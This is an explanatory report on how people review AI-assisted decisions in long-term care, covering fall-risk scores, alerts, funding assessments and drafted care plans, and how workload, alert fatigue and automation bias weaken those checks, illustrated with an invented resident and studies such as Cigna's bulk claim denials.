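# Human review of AI-assisted decisions in long-term care

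## Which long-term care decisions use AI, and where does a person check them?

Long-term care is nursing and help with daily living for people with lasting needs, at home or in a care home. The OECD's definition in *Long-Term Care Workers* (2025) covers both personal care, such as help with eating, washing and dressing, and support that helps people continue living independently. Governments, insurers and care providers now use software to set funding levels, predict when a patient can leave a nursing facility, warn staff that a resident may fall and draft staff notes. These organisations usually promise that a person checks the results. How useful that check is depends on who does it, what information they have and what they are allowed to change.

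Relatives and friends provide most long-term care. The OECD estimates that about one in eight people aged 50 or over gives informal care across 25 of its member countries. Paid staff are mainly nurses and personal carers. A separate OECD count for 2023 found 5 of these workers for every 100 people aged 65 and over, with 13 in Norway and 0.2 in Greece. In American nursing homes, certified nursing assistants provide up to 90% of direct care, according to *The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop* (Sucharitrak, 2026), a literature review by a practising nursing assistant. These assistants work under registered nurses and have no authority over clinical decisions.

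Long-term care takes about 1.5% of GDP across the OECD, and governments and social insurance pay for most of it, according to the OECD's *Spending on long-term care*. AHCA/NCAL (2026), the trade association of American care facilities, told the government in February that Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, covers 63% of residents in US nursing facilities and Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, covers 14%. Private and other payers cover the rest. *Understanding the adult social care market in England* (Li and Hussein, 2026) cites official figures showing that 37% of care-home residents paid for themselves in 2022–23. Residents who don't pay for themselves depend on a payer, which may run the calculation that determines their care without ever meeting them.

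Many residents would have difficulty disputing a decision. AHCA/NCAL describes most people in its members' facilities as living with chronic physical or cognitive impairments, and those in skilled nursing facilities are mostly over 75. Residents with dementia may not know that a score exists, and others may not want to argue with the people they rely on for daily care. A person who needs care this week also cannot easily wait for a long dispute to end. A daughter or son can dispute the decision for them, if they have one and the letter reaches that person.

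### Four kinds of output

What a system gives the person who checks it (the reviewer) is its output, and in long-term care it takes four main forms.

Most countries' long-term care systems use needs assessments, which Fabiani (2026) describes as structured procedures that convert a person's recorded limitations into eligibility and a level of benefit. For example, an assessor might record that a man cannot wash or climb stairs alone. The answers earn points, and the total puts him in the third of five funding bands. Australia uses rules like these to set home-care funding. The OECD working paper *Needs assessment and eligibility criteria in long-term care* sets out how the criteria, tools and responsible officials differ between countries.

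Predicted length of stay matters most after a patient leaves the hospital, when an insurer is paying for rehabilitation or nursing. A program such as nH Predict, which US insurers have used, compares the patient with earlier patients and might estimate that a woman with a repaired hip will be ready to go home on day 17.

Alerts warn staff that someone may be falling, about to fall or getting sicker. A contributor to Provider Magazine, an American trade journal for care homes, gives the example of a system that combines a raised heart rate, reduced mobility and missed medicines into one warning of early deterioration, where older software would have sent three separate alarms.

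The newest use of AI in long-term care is drafting notes and care plans. Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), a chapter of the London borough's staff procedures, lists voice-to-text software that helps social workers write up assessments. The social worker talks with the client, the software produces a draft, and the social worker corrects and files it.

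Sucharitrak notes that "AI" in nursing assistants' work can mean an alert threshold, a predictive model, a program that writes notes or a robot. The design matters to a reviewer because these go wrong in different ways.

A fixed scoring rule is a set of points and cut-offs that people wrote down in advance. The same answers always give the same result, and anyone who has the rule can redo the sum by hand. If the result is wrong, either an answer on the form is wrong or the rule fits this person badly. Strictly speaking, many such rules are not AI, but the reviewer has to decide whether to believe the score, much as she would with AI.

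To build a learned model, developers take records of past cases with known outcomes and use a fitting procedure to find the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. The model produces an estimate or a probability, so it is hard to tell from a single case whether it was wrong. If a model gives a resident a 10% chance of falling this month and she falls, the model may still be right, since one in ten such residents should fall. Checking whether the 10% was accurate requires comparing predictions with outcomes over many residents.

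A generative system such as ChatGPT produces new text from patterns in a large body of writing and from whatever the user supplies, so a reviewer can't check its output by redoing a calculation. England's care regulator, the CQC, warns in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) that such systems can present untrue information "authoritatively as fact". A draft can also leave out an important remark, with nothing in the text to show that it is missing.

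*AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Long-Term Care* (Lukkien, Stolwijk and colleagues, 2024) describes decision-support products for nurses that combine hand-written rules with machine learning, and a fall alert can come from either.

### How common is it?

Nobody has a good count of AI use in long-term care. The best American figures come from a Census Bureau survey of whether firms used AI in the last two weeks to produce goods or services. Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector*, found that the share of nursing and residential care firms that had done so rose from 3.1% in 2023 to 4.5% in 2025. The 2025 share was 8.3% for health care as a whole and 11.6% for finance and insurance. The data stop in May 2025, so they don't cover more than a year of fast change since then.

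The Census figures were probably too low even then. Scott Code of LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers, told Skilled Nursing News that most AI in nursing homes comes as features, such as fall detection, inside systems the homes already have (*Nursing Homes Lag Other Health Care Settings in AI Adoption*, 2025). A manager whose sensors came with a built-in model may well answer no to the Census question. The question also doesn't cover an insurer's prediction or a government's funding formula, which can determine a resident's care even in a home that uses no AI. Hospitals appear to be far ahead, with 71% reporting predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, according to ONC, the federal office for health IT. But that figure counts hospitals that have a specific feature, so part of the gap comes from the wording.

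England's official survey of care technology has no category for AI. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026), 43% of 1,085 providers used monitoring equipment with sensors, and 27% used no care technology. Among providers supporting ten people or fewer, only 20% had sensors. Some of these devices will contain a learned model and others are simple switches, but the survey does not separate them. Managers chose whether to respond, and the department advises against using the results to plan for the whole sector. By July 2025, 80% of registered providers had digital care records, which many AI tools need. In *Clear the fog*, a Nuffield Trust blog post from March, Lobont (2026) concluded that there is still poor understanding of how, or if, care providers use AI.

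Software companies, which have products to sell, report more striking figures. Birdie, which makes software for home-care agencies, surveyed agencies in 2026 and found that 15% of those with fewer than 20 clients used AI, compared with roughly 80% of the largest. Birdie also found that among agencies using or piloting AI, 63% used ChatGPT and only 29% used AI built into their care software. In the United States, Axxess said in announcing its *2026 Industry Growth Insights Report* that fewer than one in four care-at-home organisations had made AI-specific investments. Investment is a poor guide to use, though, when the tool is a consumer chatbot. If Birdie's figures are roughly right, much of the AI used in English home care is not connected to the care record, and a manager who wanted to check it would not know where to look.

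### Where a person can step in

A person can catch an error at five points, from filling out the form to the final review of an old file. In the table, an "override" means that a reviewer replaces the system's result.

| Point of review | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the data | The person, the home, the family's account | Any answer, before the system calculates |
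| Approving an output | The score, date or draft, and sometimes the data behind it | The result, where the rules permit an override; otherwise at most the data |
| Responding to an alert | A message or a reading, then the resident once someone goes to look | What staff do next, but seldom the alert's settings |
| Hearing an appeal | The file, the stated reasons, new evidence from the resident or family | The decision in that one case |
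| Auditing past cases | Many records together, with what happened afterwards | The rule, the settings or the training, for later cases |

Data entry is often the only point at which the reviewer has the resident in front of her, though few people would call it review. By the time of approval, she may have only a screen to go on. Alerts can add even more distance, because the person who first judges an alarm may be somewhere else. In the Netherlands, Lukkien and colleagues explain, care centres employ staff who answer alarms and send a caregiver to the address when needed.

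Alerts draw attention only to residents the system flags, and appeals only to those who object. Both miss a resident whom the system wrongly failed to flag and who does not complain. An audit can find her if the auditor reviews files with no alert or appeal.

### What a real check needs

A nurse who signs every AI output without reading it won't catch errors, even if her sign-off comes at the right point in the process. To catch and correct an error, she needs time, evidence independent of the output, the competence to judge the output, and the authority to change the result.

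A reviewer needs enough time to look into the case while a change would still help. The CQC lists extra workload from human oversight among the risks of AI, which is a reason to budget for the checking as well as the software.

Independent evidence is the easiest condition to overlook. A nurse who compares a score with the form behind it can catch a wrong sum, but to catch wrong information on the form she needs something the system did not supply, such as the resident's gait, a relative's memory or an older record. In 2022 and 2023, Lukkien and colleagues interviewed 24 Dutch care professionals about two imaginary dashboards. One gathered readings from devices in the client's home and coloured them red, orange or green. The other also predicted events such as a fall and recommended what to do. Participants were describing what they expected of systems nobody had yet used, and most had a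 formal role in digitisation, but the two designs still illustrate a trade-off. The second would save more work but give a busy nurse less reason to check the readings or visit the client.

Competent review requires knowing both care and the tool. An experienced carer may see at once that a resident is unsteady but not know what data the score used or for which residents it tends to be inaccurate. Sucharitrak cites a Swedish survey in which only 52.1% of assistant nurses had training in welfare technology, the local term for digital aids in care.

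Authority means that the reviewer can change the result and have the change take effect. A reviewer who can only leave comments does not have authority, and neither does one who is reprimanded for every override.

No single person needs all four. A nursing assistant can notice a possible mistake, a nurse can judge it, and a manager can decide what to do. In a well-run home, most mistakes come to light this way. But the check then depends on each person passing the message to the next, and having more of one does not make up for lacking another. More time, for example, does not help a reviewer who is not allowed to change the answer.

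### One fall-risk score, from admission to care plan

An invented case shows how each condition can fail. Mrs Hall is 84, has moderate dementia and arrives at a care home from hospital on a Friday afternoon. The home's software uses a machine-learning model to calculate a fall-risk score from her admission form, and a generative tool to draft a care plan from the score and the form.

A nurse is filling in the form's question about falls in the past year. The hospital's letter mentions none, and Mrs Hall says she has never fallen. Her daughter, who picked her up off the kitchen floor in March, has gone to move the car, so the nurse enters "none". Ten minutes with the daughter would have corrected the answer, but the medicine round is due. Missing history of this kind is common. According to a federal brief cited by AHCA/NCAL, only 17% of US hospitals in 2023 could routinely send long-term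 and post-acute care providers electronic information that the providers' systems could use.

A nurse has to approve a model's estimate, shown in green, that Mrs Hall has a 9% chance of falling in the next month. Her screen shows the score and the answers she typed an hour ago, which are almost bound to agree because the score is based on those answers. She would learn something new by watching Mrs Hall get out of a chair. The nurse also has no way of knowing that the developers fitted the model mainly on residents without dementia, who give more reliable accounts of their own falls. AHCA/NCAL wants regulators to require that tools like this be validated on older people with chronic impairments, but a validation report helps a nurse only if someone has taught her what it means for the resident she is assessing.

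The drafting tool then writes that Mrs Hall walks independently and needs no checks at night, and leaves out the percentage. The next person to read the plan cannot tell from it that the statement about her walking began with a question nobody asked.

At two in the morning a nursing assistant finds Mrs Hall crossing her room from the bed to the wardrobe to the chair, holding on to each. The assistant has better evidence than anyone else in the building, but she cannot change the score or the plan. She can mention what she saw at handover, if there is time, though she may assume the plan rests on something she has not seen. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output, or the lack of one, despite evidence against it, also discourages her from speaking up. A low score triggers no alert, so nobody else has a reason to check on Mrs Hall.

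No appeal will help, because usually only staff see a fall-risk score, and the daughter does not know there is anything to dispute. The remaining check is the manager's audit. If she pulls only the files of high-risk residents to see whether staff followed their plans, she will miss Mrs Hall, whose score was low. The manager could find Mrs Hall's file by sampling low scores too, or by working backwards from the list of falls, but the second method finds it only after Mrs Hall has fallen.

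## What happens when outputs arrive faster than staff can check them?

The nurse who admitted Mrs Hall skipped a ten-minute conversation because the medicine round was due. AI can save staff time, but someone also has to check every score, alert and draft. Suppose a nurse has 120 minutes in her shift for checking and receives 60 outputs, which leaves two minutes for each. If a full check takes six minutes, because she has to read the output, look at the form behind it and see the resident, she can fully check 20 and has no time for the other 40.

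She could instead spend two minutes on each of the 60 outputs. Suppose three of them are wrong. If she fully checks 20 chosen at random, she will see one of the three on average. If she spends two minutes on each output, she will see all three, but will only have time to compare each one with its form. As with Mrs Hall's score, the output will probably match the form even when an answer on the form is wrong.

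Utilisation is the amount of review work arriving divided by the amount staff can do in the same time. Here, 60 outputs need 360 minutes of review and staff have 120 minutes, so utilisation is 300%. Green, in *Queueing Theory and Modeling*, a chapter on the mathematics of waiting in health care, explains that capacity must exceed average demand. At 100% utilisation or more, the backlog keeps growing until people start to leave the queue, as patients do when they leave an emergency department before seeing a doctor. A backlog of care plans keeps growing until staff drop some or sign them unread.

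### Waits get long well before 100%

A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time eventually checks every output, but the wait may be much longer than her manager expects.

Managers can use Little's law to estimate quickly how long care plans take to get through review. Under this law, the average number of items in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one spends there. If 30 care plans arrive a day and 90 are waiting or under review, the average plan takes three days to get through. As long as the backlog is roughly stable, managers can work this out by counting files, without timing anyone.

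Predicting the wait in advance takes a model of how work arrives. In the simplest one, a single reviewer clears μ items an hour on average, λ items arrive an hour at random, and the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its check is 1/(μ − λ) hours. For a reviewer who needs six minutes per check, and so clears ten an hour, the results are:

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average time until checked | Items waiting or under review |
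|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

Increasing arrivals from 8 to 9.5 outputs an hour adds 19% more work, but each output then takes four times as long to get through review, including the wait. Random arrivals come in bunches. The reviewer can't save ten idle minutes at three o'clock for a rush at four, so she needs enough slack to clear each bunch before the next one arrives.

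The formula assumes that items arrive one at a time, independently of each other and at a constant average rate. It also assumes that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few very long ones. Finally, it assumes that the reviewer never takes a break, that no item leaves the queue unchecked, and that the queue has run long enough for its average length to stabilise.

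Most of these assumptions don't hold in care homes. Drafts pile up at the end of a shift, and a fall can take the nurse away from her screen for an hour. In a hospital example from Green, admissions to one surgical intensive care unit ranged from 1.44 a day on Sundays to 4.40 on Fridays. A calculation from the weekly average put the chance of waiting for a bed at 39%, which was far too low for the middle of the week and too high for quieter days. The minutes in the table are therefore not reliable estimates for any real home. The steep rise near 100% is more dependable, because it appears in every kind of queue Green describes.

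Items wait longer when checks vary in length. With eight arrivals an hour, an item in the simple model waits 24 minutes before the reviewer starts on it. If every check took exactly six minutes, the wait would be 12 minutes. If six of every seven checks took two minutes and the seventh required half an hour on the phone with a family, the average check would still take six minutes, but the wait would rise to 44 minutes.

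Items also wait longer when the team is small, even if each reviewer is equally busy. Two reviewers who share a list of 16 items an hour are each as busy as one reviewer with eight, but an item waits only about 11 minutes before one of them starts on it. A small home with one nurse on duty at night doesn't get this shorter wait.

### What gives way

Staff who can't keep up can let the work wait, check less carefully, approve in bulk, or arrange for fewer alerts to reach them.

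A delay in review harms different people depending on when the output takes effect. If the output needs approval first, the person who needs help has to wait, as many older Australians do for home care. If it takes effect immediately, as Mrs Hall's care plan did, the resident lives with any mistake until someone reviews the output.

Shorter checks do the most harm to residents whose results are wrong for reasons that don't show on the screen, such as a fall that nobody recorded. How many errors a hurried reviewer catches also depends on how much the reviewer trusts the output. Bulk approval removes the individual check, so it harms anyone who gets a wrong result and doesn't object.

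Raising the alert threshold, so that the software warns staff only when signs of trouble are stronger, reduces interruptions. It also makes the software more likely to miss residents whose signs are real but weak. Nurses don't find out about these missed warnings, so they can't complain about them as they can about false alarms.

Delay is the only one of the four that shows up in a backlog report. The other three make the queue look shorter, so a manager who judges review by the number of outstanding items will see them as improvements.

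### 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-documented case of bulk approval comes from general health insurance and predates the current wave of AI. In 2023, the US investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a system at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. A Cigna team had listed the tests and procedures the company accepted for each illness. The software used this fixed list, with nothing learned from data, to flag claims that didn't match, and Cigna's doctors signed the denials.

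According to internal documents the reporters saw, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims at a time. One medical director (the insurers' term for a doctor who reviews claims) denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

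At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At six minutes each, they would take 30,000 hours, or about 90 doctors working full time. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it less expensive to pay for cheap tests than to refuse them. Signing denials in batches made it profitable to refuse these claims too. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, its staff estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million.

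Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happened after patients had received the service, so they never resulted in a denial of care. Cigna didn't answer the reporters' detailed questions about the numbers.

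Cigna's planning documents estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. In 2023, two Cigna members sued in a federal court in California. The Hospitalist reported that they alleged Cigna had broken state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim.

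Cigna's point about timing matters for long-term care because a patient who loses a PXDX decision gets a bill, while someone who needs nursing and can't pay for it may lose the nursing. The reporters could work out the 1.2 seconds because Cigna tracked how many cases each doctor cleared. A care provider that records only who signed couldn't tell a six-minute check from a one-second click.

### Sorting by risk

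If staff can't check everything, checking the most urgent cases first seems sensible. Many AI products are marketed as helping with this, and they can when their urgency scores are good. But sorting cases doesn't create more review time, so checking some sooner makes others wait longer.

Suppose the reviewer who clears ten items an hour and receives eight now has a risk score that marks two of the eight as urgent. Each time she finishes an item, she takes an urgent one next if any are waiting. Under the same assumptions as before, urgent items wait an average of six minutes before she starts them and the others wait 30, compared with an average of 24 for all items without sorting. A resident who belongs in the urgent group but has a low score therefore waits, on average, five times as long as she should.

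With 9.5 items arriving an hour, two of them still urgent, urgent items wait about 7 minutes and the others about 143, so the underrated resident waits 20 times as long as she should. In this model the ratio is always 1/(1 − utilisation), so a wrong score delays a resident most where staff are busiest. Sorting is also most attractive there. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), a mathematical study from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found that software for prioritising medical images saves the most time in busy, short-staffed settings.

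Hospital simulations show the same trade-off with more realistic numbers. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, used data from a Hamburg university hospital to simulate about a million chest X-rays. Without sorting, a report on a patient with a collapsed lung took 80.1 minutes on average and 890 at most. When a model moved X-rays it flagged as urgent up the list, the average fell to 35.6 minutes, but the longest wait rose to 1,178 minutes. At the setting they used, the model missed 18% of collapsed lungs, and those patients could end up at the back of the list.

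A more sensitive setting, which missed only 5%, raised the longest wait again, to 1,293 minutes, probably because the model also moved more patients without a collapsed lung to the front. Moving any X-ray that had waited too long straight to the front worked better. This cut the longest wait to 979 minutes and raised the average only slightly, to 38.5.

An AI tool that looks for one condition can also make patients with another wait longer. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled a queue of brain scans with one AI tool, which looked for blocked arteries. No tool looked for bleeding around the brain, which is also urgent. At the setting that saved the most time for patients with a blocked artery, patients with a bleed waited up to 15 minutes longer than they would have without AI. When the tool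 produced more false positives, that delay grew to about 50 minutes, and patients with a blocked artery saved less time. In a care home, a fall-risk tool could similarly keep sending staff to unsteady residents while someone with an infection waits.

The Hamburg simulation cleared the whole list once a day, so every patient got a report. A care home has no guarantee of clearing its list. If the nurse with 60 outputs always fully checks the 20 highest scores, a resident whose score stays low never gets a check. If she picked 20 at random each shift, that resident would have an 87% chance of at least one check in five shifts. Mrs Hall, with her green 9%, would have had a good chance of a visit in her first week. But random selection would also reach some high-risk residents late, so it isn't obviously better overall.

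### Why most alerts can be false when the system is 90% accurate

Suppose a home monitors 50 residents for 20 days, or 1,000 resident-days, and an event that needs a response happens on 2% of those days. The system's sensitivity, the share of these events that trigger an alert, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of uneventful days without an alert, is also 90%.

Staff get true alerts for 18 of the 20 real events and no alert for the other two. They also get false alerts on 98 of the 980 uneventful days, or 10%. Only 18 of the 116 alerts are correct, so the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) is about 16%. The system classifies 90% of days correctly, but false alerts far outnumber true ones because so few days have a real event.

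| Per 1,000 resident-days | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 18 | 18 |
| False alerts | 98 | 49 |
| Missed events | 2 | 2 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 27% |

Raising specificity to 95% halves the false alerts, but nearly three in four alerts are still wrong. The second column also applies only if a better model or better sensors raised specificity without lowering sensitivity. A home that raises the alert threshold instead will usually lose some true alerts as well. If sensitivity drops to 80%, staff miss four events instead of two.

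The first column works out to about six alerts a day for the 50 residents. At six minutes each, they take about 35 minutes to check, which a home could probably manage. Problems arise when the events are rarer or there are more systems.

*Alarming and/or Alerting Device Effectiveness in Reducing Falls in Long-Term Care*, a 2019 systematic review, reports an average of 1.6 falls per bed per year, or a fall on about 0.4% of resident-days. Because falls are so rare, an alert system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would produce about four true alerts and 100 false ones per 1,000 resident-days, so about one alert in 26 would be correct.

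Indian Link, an Australian news outlet, reported in 2025 on a tool from Telstra Health and RMIT University that scans aged-care records for 36 signs of deterioration and links them to risks such as falls and depression. The report included no accuracy figures. But if a home received a separate alert for each sign, each with a specificity of 99% and independent of the others, about 30% of days when a resident showed none of the signs would produce at least one false alert. Among 50 such residents, about 15 would have a false alert each day. In practice the signs overlap, so the actual figure would be lower, and combining them into one warning would reduce it further.

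The contributor to Provider Magazine recommends combining and ranking alerts, but warns of a second round of alert fatigue if homes do it badly. The article gives no data either way. Some developers want a language model to help. *Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* (2025) describes a design that combines one with hand-written rules. A filter like this might spare staff many false alarms, but homes would need an audit to find any real alarms it had suppressed.

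### What staff do with alarms

Evidence from care homes is thin, and the trials of machine-learning systems are tiny. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* (2017) tested a wearable machine-learning fall detector on nine residents of a Canadian care home. Over 214 hours, it detected the only fall and raised ten false alarms. One fall is far too few to estimate sensitivity. The false alarms are more informative, because the same detector had raised none in nearly 29 hours with five young adults. If the care-home rate held for 50 residents wearing it day and night, staff would get about 56 false alarms a day.

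Bed alarms can look much more accurate than fall alarms because patients get out of bed far more often than they fall. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* (2017) reports 119 alarms from 31 older hospital patients over 328 days of use. Of those alarms, 68% were true, which almost always meant that the patient was trying to leave the bed. That figure doesn't show how many of those patients were in danger, which a nurse needs to know when deciding whether to run.

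The most detailed study of how care-home staff respond to alerts is about call lights, the buttons residents press for help, and involves no AI. For *Use of Notification and Communication Technology (Call Light Systems) in Nursing Homes*, Ali and Li (2020) spent 150 hours watching staff in four nursing homes in New York State, then timed responses to 201 call lights in one of them. The average response took nine minutes, and about half exceeded the home's five-minute standard. In 20 cases an assistant asked the resident to wait until she had finished with someone else, and around 3% of the time she forgot to come back. In 15 cases staff learned of the call from the resident because parts of the system were broken.

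The researchers picked that home partly because residents and families had complained about slow responses, so its response times may be worse than average. Staff in one unit had muted their alarm console, and staff in another had covered theirs with a file. In the unit with the muted console, assistants forgot to cancel the light more than 16% of the time after helping someone, which could send a colleague to the same room unnecessarily. Staff with pagers often muted them or left them at the nurses' station.

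Alarm fatigue means that people respond less, or more slowly, after hearing too many alarms. A nurse who does this may simply have learned how rarely the alarms are correct, although the name makes it sound like a weakness in the staff. If one fall alert in 26 is correct, she will be right 25 times out of 26 when she ignores one. Ali and Li describe nurses who learned to work without relying on the call light because so many calls were not urgent. Call lights are already close to a best case for accuracy because a person has usually pressed the button on purpose, so better predictions alone would not have got staff to those rooms within five minutes.

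Intensive care patients are much sicker than long-term care residents and have nurses close by, but their units show how many alarms monitoring can produce. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (2024) cites research that counted 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day. It also cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and another in which only 16.9% correctly identified a change in the patient or a fault in a machine. *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units* (2023) reports as background that nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms and that 5–13% of alarms lead to a clinical response. A valid alarm may need no action, for example when a patient's oxygen drops but recovers within seconds. Nurses may therefore have good reason to ignore most alarms from a system advertised as producing 70% valid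 alarms.

### How much time is there to begin with?

In the homes that Ali and Li observed, each nursing assistant looked after 8 to 13 residents, and each licensed practical nurse, who gives out medicines and takes vital signs, looked after 9 to 14. An assistant with 13 residents and an eight-hour shift has 37 minutes for each resident, including washing, dressing, meals, the toilet and paperwork. One six-minute check per resident would take 16% of that time, or 10% of the hour she would have for each of eight residents. The staffing ratios come from a handful of American homes observed before 2020, and staffing was lower on evenings and nights, when a resident like Mrs Hall might be up and walking.

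Staff often have no spare time for a new task. Ali and Li found assistants staying after their shifts or giving up their breaks to update the electronic records. At shift change, staff are supposed to pass on what they have noticed about residents, but only two or three people normally made the rounds because the others were busy with tasks such as charting. If checking AI outputs takes time from the rounds, staff lose a chance to catch the same errors in person.

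High turnover, which Ali and Li list among the problems that researchers blame for poor care in nursing homes, also slows review. A nurse who has known a resident for two years can often tell at a glance that a score is wrong, while her replacement has to read the file. Suppose the experienced nurse needs six minutes per check and the new one needs nine. If six items arrive an hour, the average time until an item is checked would rise from 15 minutes to an hour and a half.

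## Do reviewers notice when the AI is wrong?

A nurse who has six minutes to review each output can still approve wrong ones. She sees the system's answer before she looks at the form or the resident, which makes it hard to judge the case independently. Automation bias, or trusting the system over the evidence, leads to two kinds of error.

A reviewer makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong output. For example, a score puts a man at high risk of falling, and the nurse stops him from going into the garden alone, although she saw him climb the stairs that morning. A reviewer makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the system gave no warning. The assistant who found Mrs Hall holding on to the furniture at two in the morning would have made this error if she had done nothing because she assumed that a resident in real danger would have a higher score.

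Reviewing outputs does little to catch errors of omission. In the earlier example of an alert system that was 90% accurate, staff who checked every alert carefully could recognise all 98 false ones but would find neither of the two events the system missed, because those events triggered no alert.

Reviewers can also reject outputs that are right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, uses "over-reliance" for accepting incorrect advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. A nurse can do both in one shift. Telling her to trust the software less may fix her over-reliance but worsen her under-reliance, unless she also gets better at distinguishing good outputs from bad ones.

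### How many errors are left after review?

Suppose a system gets a share e of its outputs wrong. The reviewer recognises a share d of the wrong ones (her detection rate), and she wrongly changes a share f of the correct ones. If she properly corrects every error she detects, the share of results that are wrong after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The left-hand term counts wrong outputs she accepted, and the right-hand term counts correct outputs she made wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about used cars, divides errors the same way. In a yes-or-no task with fixed advice, people can be right only by agreeing with correct advice or overriding incorrect advice.

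For 1,000 outputs, 5% of them wrong, the formula gives:

| Review | Wrong outputs let through | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| d = 60%, f = 1% | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| d = 20%, f = 5% | 40 | 47.5 | 87.5 |

The reviewer in the last row leaves more errors than the software would have made alone. She also changes more results than the reviewer above her, about 58 compared with 40, so a manager who counted overrides might think she was more careful.

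Review reduces errors only when ed is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, and f is the share of good outputs she spoils. If 5% of outputs are wrong, d has to be more than 19 times f. If 1% are wrong, it has to be more than 99 times f. At that 1% error rate, a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 1% of good ones would leave 13.9 errors per 1,000 outputs, compared with 10 if nobody checked. So a reviewer who reduces errors now can end up adding them when the system improves, even if she works exactly as before. In practice she might override less often as the system improved, which would help.

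The formula treats all errors as equally bad. In a care home, an unnecessary night check may only disturb a resident's sleep, while a missed fall risk could lead to a broken hip. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as wrongly changing a correct one, even the weaker reviewer prevents about twice as much harm as they cause.

A single detection rate can also hide which errors the reviewer catches. A reviewer who misses every unrecorded fall would not help Mrs Hall, but might still score 60% by finding every arithmetic mistake.

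### What nurses did with misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, ran the most informative experiment with nurses and published it in npj Digital Medicine. They write in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases. The students were mostly undergraduates, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025).

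Participants always saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, AI annotations highlighting relevant data, both, or neither. They rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

Compared with working without AI, participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other patients when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A 100% loss means, roughly, that they no longer told the two groups apart at all, and a larger loss means that they worried more about the safe patients than about the emergencies.

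The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily without it. Human review is supposed to help in such cases, but once participants saw a misleading prediction, they consistently got them wrong too, even though the data that contradicted the prediction was on the same screen. Follow-up analyses by Morey and his colleagues suggest that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was right, and that seeing one changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers do not attribute the errors to laziness.

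If every prediction were either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, nurses would perform better on average with the AI until about a third of its predictions were misleading. A care home where far fewer predictions were misleading could therefore report an overall improvement, even though the residents with misleading scores would be much worse off than if the nurse had never seen a score.

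The study included only 12 licensed nurses, and all participants judged people they didn't know from charts, without being able to check on them in person. The percentages measure how far ratings moved, not how often participants noticed the formula's errors.

*Evaluation of an approach to clinical decision support for preventing inpatient falls* describes a fall-prediction algorithm that a hospital introduced on four nursing units in 2020. The nurses could see the patients, and in a few cases they changed a rating from "no risk" to "at risk". Some had noticed, for example, that the patient seemed to have lost strength, which the record did not yet show. The paper calls this intuition, but such observations are the independent evidence that a reviewer needs. It also describes six falls among patients whom the algorithm had rated as no risk because data was missing from the record. Missing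 data also caused Mrs Hall's low score, and comparing the score with the record would not have exposed the mistake in either case.

### Twelve minutes per case

Qualified professionals with more time may do better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about 12 minutes each, and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

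Physicians who received error-free AI suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed suggestions in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with good advice, its first-choice diagnoses were right only about 62% of the time on the other three.

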